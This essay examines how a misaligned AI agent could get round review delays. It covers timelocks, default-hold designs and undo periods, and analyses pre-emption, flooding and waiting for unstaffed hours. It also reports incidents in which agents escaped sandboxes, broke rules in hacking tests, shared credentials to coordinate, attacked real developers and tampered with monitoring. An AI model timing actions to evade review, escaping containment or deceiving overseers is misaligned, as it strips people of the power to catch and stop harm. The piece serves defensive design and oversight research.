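# How a misaligned AI agent could exploit delays meant for human review, and whether random or adaptive delays help

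## How a review delay works and where it can fail

A time-lock holds a proposed action for a set time before it can run. Something outside the proposer enforces the wait, so the proposer cannot skip it, and people can use the time to review the action and cancel it. Blockchain projects have used time-locks for years to guard shared money and software. Companies now face a similar problem with AI agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes these agents as AI systems that plan on their own, use outside tools and carry out long chains of actions with less human involvement. Such an agent can delete files, send payments or change who has access to a database, at any hour and faster than a person can follow.

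A delay works best when the proposer makes honest mistakes. It is harder to guard against a misaligned agent, meaning an AI agent that pursues aims its operators did not intend and would reject. If that agent knows about the delay, it can consider the length of the wait, the number of reviewers and their working hours when deciding what to propose and when. Whether the delay still offers protection then depends on fairly mundane details of its design.

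### From proposal to execution

Blockchain software describes those details most exactly, because every rule has to exist as code. OpenZeppelin's *Timelock Controller* documents a widely copied smart contract, which is a program that runs on a blockchain and can hold assets. A proposal in this contract is either Unset, Waiting, Ready or Done. It starts as Unset. When a proposer schedules it, the contract records it and starts a timer, and the proposal becomes Waiting. The proposer chooses the delay, which must be at least the minimum. Scheduling also opens the review window, which is the time between an action entering the queue and the moment it can run. Anyone with the right to cancel can return the proposal to Unset. If nobody does, it automatically becomes Ready when the timer runs out, and an executor can then trigger the action, which makes it Done.

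Nothing in this sequence records whether anyone reviewed the proposal. The contract measures only time, so a proposal becomes Ready in the same way whether ten people studied it or nobody opened it. Review depends on people paying attention during the delay.

Cancellation also gives only limited protection. The proposer can schedule a cancelled action again with a fresh timer, so reviewers may have to cancel it repeatedly. In the original design, a Ready proposal never expires, so one that nobody cancelled can run months later in circumstances that no reviewer considered. OpenZeppelin's *Timelock API Reference* describes a newer version for the Sui blockchain that adds a grace period. If nobody runs a Ready action within that period, it becomes Expired and can only be cancelled. Aave, a lending protocol, uses the same idea for one of its markets, allowing two days for a veto and then five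 days in which the change can run. A change that hasn't run by then has to go through a vote again.

The contract separates the permissions to propose, to cancel, to execute and to administer the other three. Executing is the least sensitive, since an executor can only trigger actions that have already waited, and some projects open that role to everybody. Anyone who could shorten the delay at will could bypass it, so the lock normally holds the administration permission itself, and a proposal to shorten the minimum delay has to wait out the current one. In the Sui version, changing the minimum also does not affect the timing of actions already in the queue.

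By default, OpenZeppelin also lets the initial proposers cancel any pending proposal. This is convenient among colleagues, but an AI agent with this right could cancel a proposal to lengthen the delay or remove the agent's permissions. An agent should therefore have permission only to propose.

### A separate power to cancel

The Ethereum Name Service (ENS), which gives blockchain addresses readable names, is an example of a community that took the cancelling role seriously. It is governed by a DAO, an organisation whose token holders vote on proposals that software then carries out. A proposal that passes waits two days in a time-lock. The voting contract could cancel a waiting proposal, but alextnetto.eth, in *[EP5.7] [Social] Security Council*, pointed out that a cancellation had to go through the same voting process as the attack, so anyone who had bought enough votes to pass a malicious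 proposal could also block its cancellation.

In 2024 the ENS DAO created a security council of eight people whose only power is to cancel waiting proposals. ENS (2026) introduced the current council in July. Five of the eight members must agree to a cancellation, up from four under the old council, and their power lasts until 16 July 2028. They may cancel proposals that breach the ENS constitution or that succeed because of fraud, bribery or borrowed votes, but not budgets that are merely unpopular. The power has an expiry date because, as alextnetto.eth noted, a captured council could cancel every proposal, including one to abolish the council.

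The veto nearly lapsed in the summer of 2026. According to The Defiant's *ENS DAO Votes to Seat New Security Council*, a first attempt at renewal failed after the co-founder Nick Johnson, who controls an estimated half of the delegated votes, opposed it over the choice of members. Voters approved a different slate four days before the old term ended. In the forum thread *[6.45] Renewal of the Security Council*, one participant objected that the council cannot stop the largest token holder, as it was meant to, if that holder can eject it. Any veto depends on the rule that grants it, so an AI agent that could edit its reviewers' permissions could likewise remove their power to stop it.

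In August 2026 the DAO added a second, stricter timelock. The Block's *ENS Foundation takes administrative control of $65 million Endowment following tokenholder vote* (2026) reports that token holders gave the ENS Foundation administrative control of an endowment of about $65 million. A technical review in the forum thread *[Draft] [Executable] Next Era of ENS DAO* sets out the permissions. Only the Foundation can schedule a transaction, which then waits nine days. The security council can cancel it during that time, and afterwards anyone can execute it. The Foundation cannot shorten the delay or remove the veto without giving the council a chance to cancel the change, because either change would have to go through the same queue.

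The review also found two older permissions that bypass the lock. One lets a working group draw 30 ETH (the currency of the Ethereum blockchain) every 25 days. The DAO's voters had read that all endowment transactions would pass through the nine-day wait, but only those on the main route did. Even on that route, the council could still miss the window, or its veto could lapse in 2028 without renewal.

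Reviewers also need to see what will actually run. ENS describes a 2023 attack on Tornado Cash, a service that hides the origin of payments, in which the code that voters had examined behaved differently once the proposal had passed. A longer delay would not have helped, because voters were reviewing the wrong thing. Similarly, when an agent asks to delete files, the request should name them, and the agent should be unable to change the list afterwards. The lock's own code can also be flawed. In August 2021, OpenZeppelin fixed a flaw in its contract that allowed some account holders to cut the delay to zero immediately.

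### When nobody answers

These blockchain locks are all default-execute, meaning the action runs when time is up unless somebody cancels it. Under the alternative, default-hold, an action never runs until somebody approves it. Several recent designs for AI agents lean towards default-hold. In *Right to History* (2026), a held action that reaches its time limit counts as rejected. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) lets an organisation choose whether a timed-out action ends or stays on hold, and neither option executes it. *Faramesh* (2026) adds a check after the human one. An approval only updates the system's record of its own state, and the policy test then runs again on the action, so an approval based on old facts may not be enough.

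A simple model shows how much the choice of default matters. Let r be the probability that a reviewer properly checks a harmful action before the window closes, and d the probability that a reviewer who checks it recognises the harm. Under default-execute, the action runs unless a reviewer both checks it and recognises the harm, so it runs with probability 1 − rd. Under default-hold, it runs only if a reviewer checks it and wrongly approves it, which has probability r(1 − d). The difference is 1 − r, the probability that nobody properly checks the action in time, and it does not depend on d.

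Suppose reviewers recognise 80% of the harmful actions they check. If they check 90% of the queue, a harmful action runs 28% of the time under default-execute and 18% under default-hold. If they check only 30%, the figures are 76% and 6%. Anything that reduces the share of actions reviewers check therefore makes default-execute more dangerous and default-hold safer, as long as the recognition rate, d, stays the same. A tired reviewer who approves actions without checking them carefully would lower d, and more harmful actions would run under both rules.

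If nobody looks at a legitimate action, which again happens with probability 1 − r, it runs on time under default-execute but stalls under default-hold. This is a real drawback, and AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, warns against approval steps without timeouts because agents stall when reviewers are away. It recommends passing the request to a second reviewer or falling back to a safe default. It is hard to see how running an irreversible action could be the safe default. Treating silence as consent is easier to justify for the two-day ENS lock, because token holders have voted for the action before the delay starts. There is no such vote for transactions in the nine-day endowment lock, or for a deletion that an agent decides on by itself.

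### Delay before, undo after

Some systems run the action at once and give people time to reverse it. AWS's middle tier works roughly this way, letting medium-risk actions go ahead and notifying the operator. An undo period has an advantage over a delay because people notice real effects. If an agent deletes a folder, a colleague who can't find it will complain within the hour, but nobody will miss the folder while the deletion is still queued.

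The undo only helps if the old state can be restored. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts AI agents' actions into five classes on that basis and gives each class a default policy. These policies involve acting, asking or refusing, but not delaying, so the last column below extends the paper's scheme.

| Class | Recovery test | Default policy | Use of a delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing changes outside the agent | Act | None |
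| R1, restorable | The agent can write back a recorded earlier state that no outsider has seen | Act, then notify | None; an undo period is enough |
| R2, compensable | A known further step reaches an acceptable result at a bounded cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget | Default-execute is defensible |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time | Default-hold |
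| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act autonomously | Default-hold, whatever the length of the delay |

An R4 action that runs because nobody responded within 24 hours is effectively autonomous, so a longer default-execute delay does not solve the problem in the bottom row. The class depends on circumstances as much as on the type of action. Deleting a private file is R1 if the system has confirmed a full backup beforehand and the agent can restore it; otherwise it can be R4. A message to an outsider stays R4 even if the sender can delete it, because the recipient may have read it.

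Waghmare and Sufi also tested what an undo does to other people's work. When a colleague had edited a different paragraph of a file after the agent's change, restoring the old snapshot erased the colleague's edit in all four test files. A more careful merge removed only the agent's change. Where both edits touched the same line, the merge stopped and left the decision to a person. Dropping a database table that the agent had created also destroyed a row that somebody had added since. Unlike a delay before the action, an undo period therefore gets riskier the longer it runs, because there is more later work that the undo could destroy.

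A delay for the top two classes also wouldn't have to affect most of what an agent does. In a registry of 536 tools, Waghmare and Sufi place 154 in R3 or R4, so about 71% of the tools could run without a delay. That share is probably too high, because when Sufi reviewed 148 of the labels with AI assistance, 67 came out higher than in the registry and only six lower.

For most agent systems, outsiders cannot tell where a person could step in. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, audited 63 public artifacts about AI agents, of which 46 were research papers and the rest mostly technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. The agents' use of tools was clearly visible in 40 artifacts, and some trace of their activity was clearly visible in 37. The placement of checkpoints was clearly visible in 6. To count, an artifact had to describe a pause or review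 before a consequential action and make clear both the timing and the kind of action. Recovery was clearly visible in 2 artifacts, and merely retrying a failed task did not count.

Most of the remaining artifacts received a "partial" rating, 40 for checkpoints and 38 for recovery. They mention human review or rollback but not when the review happens or which effects the rollback covers. One person did the main coding, and the two researchers chose artifacts that were rich in detail. Companies may also have controls they do not publish. The counts therefore reflect what a reader can verify, and the true number of systems without a checkpoint could be much lower.

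### An operations agent with a 24-hour lock

For example, a company might use an operations agent to tidy up its storage. The agent's deletions wait 24 hours and then run unless somebody cancels them. Two reviewers work Monday to Friday from 9:00 to 17:00, and each needs ten minutes to check one action properly. Their reviewer capacity, the number of actions they can properly check in a given time, is therefore 12 an hour, or 96 a day.

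The company would say it has a 24-hour review window, but in midweek the window includes only eight staffed hours, when reviewers are at work, whatever time a deletion enters the queue. A deletion that enters at noon on Tuesday, for example, gets five staffed hours that afternoon and three the next morning. The clock also runs through the other sixteen hours, though a company could build one that counts only staffed hours. The rule is cheap and will look adequate as long as the agent behaves, but judged by the reversibility classes, it is too weak for any deletion without a backup.

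*The Veto Variable* (2026), a theoretical paper on human override, divides the power to stop an AI system into the capacity to intervene, which requires a working switch, and the propensity to use it, which depends partly on what people know. At three on a Wednesday morning, the company's cancel button works, but nobody is awake to see what needs cancelling. The time-lock provides the capacity, but the propensity depends largely on staffing and the length of the review queue.

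This arrangement can fail even when no agent is misaligned. A mistaken agent might misread a folder name and propose deleting the wrong folder. A fast agent might propose 400 legitimate deletions in an hour because the clean-up requires them, leaving reviewers with more than four days of work and one day to do it. Neither agent chooses its timing or volume to escape review, and the mistaken one should stop once somebody corrects it. A misaligned agent has a reason to choose them that way, because a cancellation would block its aim. Reviewers may not be able to tell the three apart, since 400 deletions look much the same in a queue whatever the agent's reason for proposing them. Planning for the misaligned case is safer for the people who run the lock, because a lock that works against a misaligned agent will usually handle haste and error as well.

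A misaligned agent could try three strategies against the company's lock. If it expects a restriction, it could act early and do the damage before any review begins (pre-emption). It could submit so many actions, or such complex ones, that the two reviewers cannot check them all in time (flooding). It could also propose the deletion when few or none of the hours in the 24-hour delay will be staffed.

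## What an AI agent needs in order to plan around a delay

To use any of these strategies deliberately, the company's operations agent would need four things. It would have to know that the 24-hour lock exists and which actions it covers. It would have to keep track of the time and of when the two reviewers are at work. If the plan took longer than one session or involved several copies of the agent, it would need a way to pass the plan from one session or copy to another. Finally, it would need a motive, but a tendency left by training to pursue something its operators would reject is enough, even if that tendency is nothing like a human wish.

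Pre-emption, flooding and waiting for an unstaffed period make very different demands.

| Requirement | Pre-emption | Flooding | Waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the delay | That a restriction is coming | That unchecked actions run, and roughly how many the reviewers can check | That the clock keeps running while nobody is at work |
| Time and staffing | Hardly any | A rough idea of the queue | The date, the hour and the reviewers' timetable |
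| Carrying a plan | Unnecessary | Only if several copies share the work | Necessary, unless each new session arrives at the same plan |
| Motive | Can be momentary | Has to last for hours | Has to last through days or weeks of normal work |

An agent needs patience to wait, because its plan may fail before it can act. Suppose there is a 5% chance each day that the company replaces the model, clears its memory or changes its permissions. A plan then survives five days with probability 0.95⁵, or about 77%, and thirty days with probability 21%. In the earlier example, where reviewers checked 90% of the queue, a harmful action ran 28% of the time under default-execute. An agent that could count on nobody reviewing the queue later would therefore gain from waiting up to 24 days, since its plan would have a better than 28% chance of surviving that long. The next weekend is never more than a week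 away, so even a fairly impatient agent could wait for one. Under default-hold, the agent would gain nothing by waiting, because actions that nobody reviews don't run.

### Knowing that the delay exists

The company probably can't keep the lock secret from the agent for long. The agent may read about it in the documentation, see a scheduled time returned by the deletion tool, or notice that a folder is still there an hour after deleting it. An honest agent also needs to know that its deletions are pending, or it will propose them again. It is safer to assume that the agent knows how long the lock lasts and what it covers.

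Most of the evidence is about a slightly different question, whether models notice that someone is testing or monitoring them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) on 2 December. The main figure is given in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

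The 96% comes only from tests, so it doesn't show how well the model can recognise one. The model may wonder whether it is being tested just as often during ordinary work, in which case wondering doesn't help it tell the two apart. Two other findings in the same article concern oversight more directly. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it, and OpenAI found that its agents write noticeably less reasoning once they learn that a monitor is watching, though writing less doesn't necessarily mean they are concealing anything.

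*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic has tried to measure whether awareness of testing affects what a model does. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal states goes through each audit transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how the choices changed. A model that suspects a test might behave better than usual, or it might take more risks because it thinks the files are fake, and the test results would need opposite corrections in these two cases.

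According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic warned in its August 2026 risk report that models may understand their oversight better than researchers believe. If so, there is less reason to be confident that they cannot exploit gaps in monitoring, such as a review window with sixteen unstaffed hours. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, lists awareness of tests and oversight among the abilities that would help a misaligned model pass an alignment assessment. Passing such an assessment is therefore weaker evidence of alignment as models get better at recognising when they are being monitored.

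### Keeping track of time and staffing

*Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) notes that a language model normally receives text and has no direct access to elapsed time. An agent therefore has to work out the time from timestamps, logs or a clock tool.

*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested how well agents manage with these aids. The researchers asked three agents to work on 222 tasks for set periods of one minute to 60 hours, and measured each run with a timer that the agent could not see or change. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ended 63% of its runs within 5% of the requested time, compared with 39% for OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol and 4% for Anthropic's Fable 5.1. When the requested time for the same task was 16 times longer, Astra worked about 12 times longer and Fable just under twice as long. The gap remained when the researchers swapped the software in which Astra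 and Fable ran, so it comes mostly from the models.

These results show a capability, since the agents had been instructed to work for a full period. They also show that some agents can sit idle until a set time. In 14 of 158 Astra runs with usable transcripts, the agent appeared to finish and then explicitly slept. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko caution that this is not evidence of evading a monitor. But an agent that can wait until a requested hour probably has most of the timekeeping ability it would need to wait for Friday evening.

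Hiding the clock could make it harder for an agent to judge a delay, but it is not always practical. The researchers also asked each agent how long a finished run had taken. With the usual traces of time in view, Sol's estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.07. Without them, the factor was 5.4 for Sol and about 2.6 for Astra and Fable. Much of the error for the two OpenAI models came from short quiz questions, and on the remaining tasks Sol was off by a factor of only 1.7 and Astra by 1.4. Every transcript the researchers examined contained some trace of time, such as the duration of a tool call. An agent that tidies storage has to read file dates to do its job, so the company could not hide dates from it without making it useless.

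However, an agent that knows the date may still fail to act on it. In *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave five models an old conversation about an appointment, such as a medical check-up. They then moved a simulated clock past the appointment and asked how the user should plan the evening. Four of the models show their reasoning. In 342 of their 346 answers, these models noted in their reasoning that the date had passed, but in 116 of those 342 they still treated the appointment as upcoming. When the researchers stated outright that the date had passed, the mistake disappeared.

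A waiting agent would face a similar task, because it has to connect a stored intention with the moment when it applies. The failures are only weak reassurance for people who run a lock, because two of the four models made nearly all of the mistakes, and the newest DeepSeek model in the group made none in 84 answers. Su and colleagues also did not test the leading OpenAI or Anthropic models.

Neither study covered staffing. An agent with access to a shared calendar can see which reviewers are on leave. Blocking that access would hide individual absences such as sick days, but an agent with only a clock could still guess that an office is empty on Sunday.

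### Carrying a plan between sessions and copies

Many agents start each session knowing only what somebody, possibly the agent itself, has written down. A plan that spans several sessions therefore depends on text that survives between them, and an incident in AISI's testing shows that agents can use such text to coordinate. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AISI ran 122 attempts at simulated hacking exercises with seven models. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of those runs. In one of the ten, an agent based on Anthropic's Mythos 5 published its own account credentials so that other agents doing the same exercise could find and reuse them, and later left written instructions on how they should coordinate.

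Follow-up experiments by UK AISI suggest that a short summary can be enough for an agent to continue a plan. The Indian Express reports in *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* that the researchers took the most serious run, in which Mythos 5 had been attacking a software developer, gave the model a written summary of its actions so far, and let it continue. They repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the developer was a real person with no connection to the exercise, but the rate of attacks did not fall. In separate tests, AISI found that Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, continued sabotage at about twice the rate of Opus 4.6. The later Opus 4.7 did not appear to share the problem, and AISI stresses that it tried only a limited number of scenarios.

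Operators have more influence over an agent's memory than over its sense of time. They decide which notes the agent keeps between sessions and whether its copies can write to shared storage. They can also read what it stores, so they could discover a plan that depends on the notes. Clearing the notes every night would interrupt a long plan, but it would also make the agent worse at honest work that takes several days.

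But an agent does not strictly need memory to wait, because every session starts from the same trained model. If that model tends to misuse unstaffed hours, a new session on Saturday can do so even if Tuesday's session planned nothing, and clearing the agent's memory would not remove the tendency.

### A reason to act against the operators

The evidence on motive is the hardest to interpret, because most of it comes from tests that tempt the model to break a rule. AISI tested five OpenAI and Anthropic models on hacking exercises with clear rules and an intended route to the solution. The Decoder reports in *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* that the models broke the rules in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs without being prompted to. AISI says this need not imply an intention to deceive. It also treats the rates as lower bounds, because the automated monitor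 may have missed some cases. More capable models did not clearly cheat more often, and AISI thinks the details of training matter a great deal.

Anthropic's newer models do better on a related test. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to limit what a model can reach. The model could solve most of them only by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Anthropic rates the risk of unsafe behaviour by Mythos 5.2 in high-stakes situations as low.

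The same model also voiced suspicion more often than other recent Claude models that it was being tested. Training may have made it more willing to respect limits, or it may have become better at recognising a test. Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explains the better behaviour of newer models, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). If recognition explains much of the improvement, a rate of 3.1% in a test is weak evidence of what the model would do on a quiet weekend in a real company.

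The July incident is harder to dismiss as an artificial result because it affected real people. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs. The worst was an attempt to get malicious code into a real developer's project. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as a simulation.

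There are good reasons not to apply these rates to an office agent. AISI had switched off the companies' safety filters and allowed internet access, and the task itself was to break into a network. The models' motive was also narrow, since they broke rules to finish their assigned task. A similar motive could still lead an agent to evade a time-lock. If somebody tells the operations agent to free up space by tonight and its deletions wait 24 hours, the agent has a reason to look for a faster way to free the space, but little reason to behave well for three weeks and then strike during a public holiday. Such a plan needs an aim that outlasts the task, and there is much less evidence that models have such aims.

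Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concludes that severe, pervasive misalignment unknown to the company is very unlikely, and that the expected harm from severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts is low. But it lists as a limitation that such context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects. An agent that misbehaves only when its reviewers are away would be an example. In the documentation for its 5.1 models, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low because the recent incidents had made it less certain.

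In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi tentatively accepts the low rating but worries about how Anthropic reaches it. Each new model's assessment describes what has changed since the last one, so after a series of small, individually acceptable changes, Anthropic could still be relying on an argument that is no longer true.

### What agents have done outside tests

OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that teams of its strongest models continually test its containment by trying to reach the live internet, escape security boundaries and contact agents they should be isolated from. These tests help OpenAI find weak points and show what the models can do when instructed, but they are not evidence that the models would try this without being told.

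A model got out without such orders on Sunday, 20 September 2026, when it exploited a faulty network setting during training to reach the internet. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began to review the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. It has since built a system that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. One date is no evidence that the model chose to act on a weekend, but the three-minute response shows that weekend staff can review an alert quickly, whereas nobody at the company with the 24-hour lock would have seen it until Monday.

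An earlier incident shows that extra time does little good when nobody is watching. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their sandbox during an evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Business Today reports that OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its new monitoring, which raised an alert at the point about 30 minutes after the escape. That point was more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. During the incident, people had longer to step in than the company's 24-hour lock would have given them, but they had no alert to act on.

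The closest known case to an agent exploiting a delay comes from an investigation by Von Arx and colleagues (2026), which Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite. It describes agents, apparently from internal OpenAI runs, that used an external "heartbeat" signal to probe when their runs would end. The agents also shared information across runs through public wikis, which gave them a way to pass on what they learned about the time limit. That limit, however, restricted how long they could work and was unrelated to human review.

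None of these incidents shows an agent deliberately exploiting a delay meant for review, but that is only mildly reassuring because such a case would be hard to recognise. Shi and DiFranzo's audit found that outsiders can rarely tell where a system pauses for review, and an action that ran because nobody checked it looks the same whether or not the agent chose the timing. However, 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI agents have tried to tamper with their own records and weaken monitoring of internal work, though their written reasoning stayed transparent.

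There is even less evidence from ordinary business use, since most documented cases come from testing, training or a laboratory's internal work. A company could collect some by recording when its agent proposes each deletion and comparing the timing of risky deletions with that of routine ones. A persistent difference would be worth investigating, though a single deletion late on a Friday would mean little.

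## Acting before review begins

If the operations agent learns that the company will soon put a 24-hour lock on its deletions, it may delete the files before the lock starts. Economists have studied similar behavior among investors, who hurry to sell or withdraw their money when they think they may soon lose the chance.

### When a lock makes waiting worse

Suppose a misaligned agent can choose between a prepared action, which succeeds with probability 0.8, and a hurried one, which succeeds with probability 0.2. It does better to prepare, until it learns that the company is about to install a lock that will stop 90% of prepared actions. A prepared action would then succeed with probability 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.08, so the agent does better to act at once.

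The lock has made the agent act earlier, but it has cut the attempt's chance of success from 0.8 to 0.2. A surprise lock would have cut it to 0.08, so knowing about the lock in advance raises the agent's chance of success by 12 percentage points.

Let p be the chance that a prepared action succeeds without a lock, h the chance that a hurried action succeeds, and s the share of prepared actions that the lock stops. The agent acts early if h is greater than p(1 − s). With the numbers above, this happens when the lock stops more than 75% of prepared actions. Improving the lock beyond that point makes no difference if the agent can still act before the lock starts. Even if the lock stopped 99% of prepared actions, the agent would hurry and succeed with probability 0.2. The company would gain more by making hurried actions harder.

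The example assumes that preparation matters a lot, which may be wrong for an agent that already has permission to delete a folder and needs only seconds to do it. If a hurried action succeeded with probability 0.7, the agent would act early whenever the lock stopped more than 12.5% of prepared actions. Announcing such a lock would lower the agent's chance of success only from 0.8 to 0.7.

The agent can also choose never to act. That choice depends on what it would lose by failing, for example if the company replaced it or took away its permissions. The table sets the value of success at 1 and subtracts the loss from failure multiplied by the probability of failure.

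| Agent's choice | Chance of success | Value if failure costs 0.1 | Value if failure costs 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared action, no lock | 0.8 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Hurried action before the lock starts | 0.2 | 0.12 | −0.20 |
| Prepared action under the lock | 0.08 | −0.01 | −0.38 |
| Never acting | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the agent would lose 0.5 by failing, it would act if there were no lock, but it does best to do nothing once it expects one. If it would lose only 0.1, it hurries to act before the lock starts. The threshold between doing nothing and hurrying is 0.25. An agent that expects the company to replace it next week anyway would lose little by failing, so announcing its replacement and a new lock together would be a mistake.

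Waiting also carries a risk of discovery. With the 5% daily risk from the earlier example, a plan that takes ten days to prepare has a 60% chance of going undiscovered, and a prepared action succeeds about 48% of the time without a lock. A lock that stops 58% of prepared actions is then enough to make the agent hurry. If preparation takes more than 27 days, the agent hurries even without a lock. Frequent audits can therefore make agents hurry, as a lock does, but they also catch some agents before they act.

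### The run on money market funds

Some of the clearest evidence of pre-emption comes from US money market funds in March 2020. These funds hold short-term debt, and investors use them much like bank accounts. Prime funds lend partly to banks and companies, so they may struggle to raise cash when many investors withdraw at once. After a run in 2008, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the funds, looked for a way to slow withdrawals in a crisis.

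The U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission's 2014 rules let a prime money market fund act once its weekly liquid assets fell below 30% of its total assets. The fund could charge a withdrawal fee of up to 2% or impose a redemption gate, which stopped withdrawals for up to ten business days. Weekly liquid assets are mainly cash, government debt and securities that mature within a week. Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Liquidity Restrictions, Runs, and Central Bank Interventions*, report that two of the five commissioners voted against the reform. Commissioner Kara Stein warned that investors would rush to withdraw as a gate became more likely.

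Between 6 and 26 March 2020, as fear of the pandemic spread, investors withdrew $143 billion from US prime funds, or 19% of the funds' assets. In *Sophisticated and Unsophisticated Runs*, Cipriani and La Spada (2020) examined whether the possibility of gates had made the run worse. They compared each fund's withdrawals with its average level of liquid assets in the last quarter of 2019, when the market was calm, because funds used up liquid assets during the crisis to pay departing investors. Among funds for institutions, such as companies, a level 10 percentage points lower led to 1.1 percentage points more outflow a day, which added up to about 20% of a fund's assets over the whole run.

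Investors might have left the less liquid funds even without gates. To separate the two explanations, Cipriani and La Spada compared dollar funds based in Europe, where the rules allowed gates at one type of prime fund and not at others. The exempt funds had the same kind of investors, but their daily outflows were 1.3 points smaller. They also had lower liquidity requirements, which should have made their investors more nervous. The exempt funds priced their shares differently too, but this doesn't seem to explain the gap, because US institutional funds priced theirs the same way as the exempt funds, could impose gates, and lost 2.2 points more a day.

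Li and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by looking at the threshold for imposing gates. Outflows sped up as a fund's weekly liquid assets approached 30%. They found no such pattern in 2008, when investors also fled but the funds had no gates. A fund's daily liquid assets, the share that turns into cash within a day, did not explain the outflows in 2020. That figure should have mattered to investors worried only about getting cash quickly, but it could not trigger a gate. Only one fund fell below the 30% threshold, and it imposed neither a gate nor a fee, so the mere possibility of a gate seems to have been enough to speed up the outflows.

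The size of the effect is less certain. In late 2019, half of the US institutional funds held between 40% and 44% of their assets in weekly liquid form, so a gap of 10 points was unusual. When Cipriani and La Spada left out the two funds with the most liquid assets, the estimate fell from 1.1 points to 0.8 and became less precise. The exempt European group contained only nine funds.

Retail investors, meaning private individuals, did not respond to the threshold, and their withdrawals had no visible relation to a fund's liquid assets. They tended to leave when institutions were leaving other funds run by the same company, apparently copying better-informed investors. To act pre-emptively, as the institutions did, an investor has to know the rule and watch the trigger. An AI agent that can read the lock's documentation is in a similar position to the institutions.

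However, leaving early cost investors very little, since they could move their money into a safer government fund, often with the same company. Investors also left prime funds faster when the company running them specialised more in government funds. In the model above, h was close to p for these investors, whereas a misaligned agent may lose much more by hurrying. Investors also run partly because they expect other investors to run, and a single agent has no such reason to hurry. The run is good evidence that a restriction can prompt earlier action, but it doesn't show how likely an AI company's own agent is to hurry.

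In July 2023, the SEC abolished the gates and removed the link between fees and weekly liquid assets (SEC, 2023). In the SEC's *Statement on the Adoption of Money Market Fund Reforms*, a commissioner noted another problem with the threshold. Fund managers appeared to have kept their liquid assets above it instead of using them to pay investors, which was the purpose of holding them. Under the new rules, investors who leave late can still withdraw their money but may pay more, because institutional prime funds must charge a fee when net withdrawals exceed 5% of assets in a day, unless the cost of meeting them is negligible.

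### Trading halts and the magnet effect

Stock exchanges use a similar restriction called a circuit breaker, which halts trading after a large fall in prices. In the United States, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 index stops the whole market for 15 minutes. A 13% fall stops it again, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. The pause should give investors time to think, but expecting it may also make them sell before it begins. Economists call this the magnet effect, because the threshold seems to attract the price.

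*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) compares a model market with and without a trading halt. Vereckey explains the mechanism in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*. Investors can't sell during a halt, whatever news arrives, so they want to hold fewer shares when it starts. As the market nears the threshold that triggers a halt, more of them try to sell, and the price has to fall further to attract buyers. This makes the market more volatile and brings it even closer to the threshold.

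Chen and colleagues then looked at trades in S&P 500 futures, contracts that closely follow the index, from 2013 to 2020. As the market approached the nearest threshold, volatility and trading increased, and sharp falls became more likely. This fits the model, but it is weaker evidence than the comparison of funds with and without gates. A 6% fall in a day usually follows bad news, which can cause volatility even without a circuit breaker.

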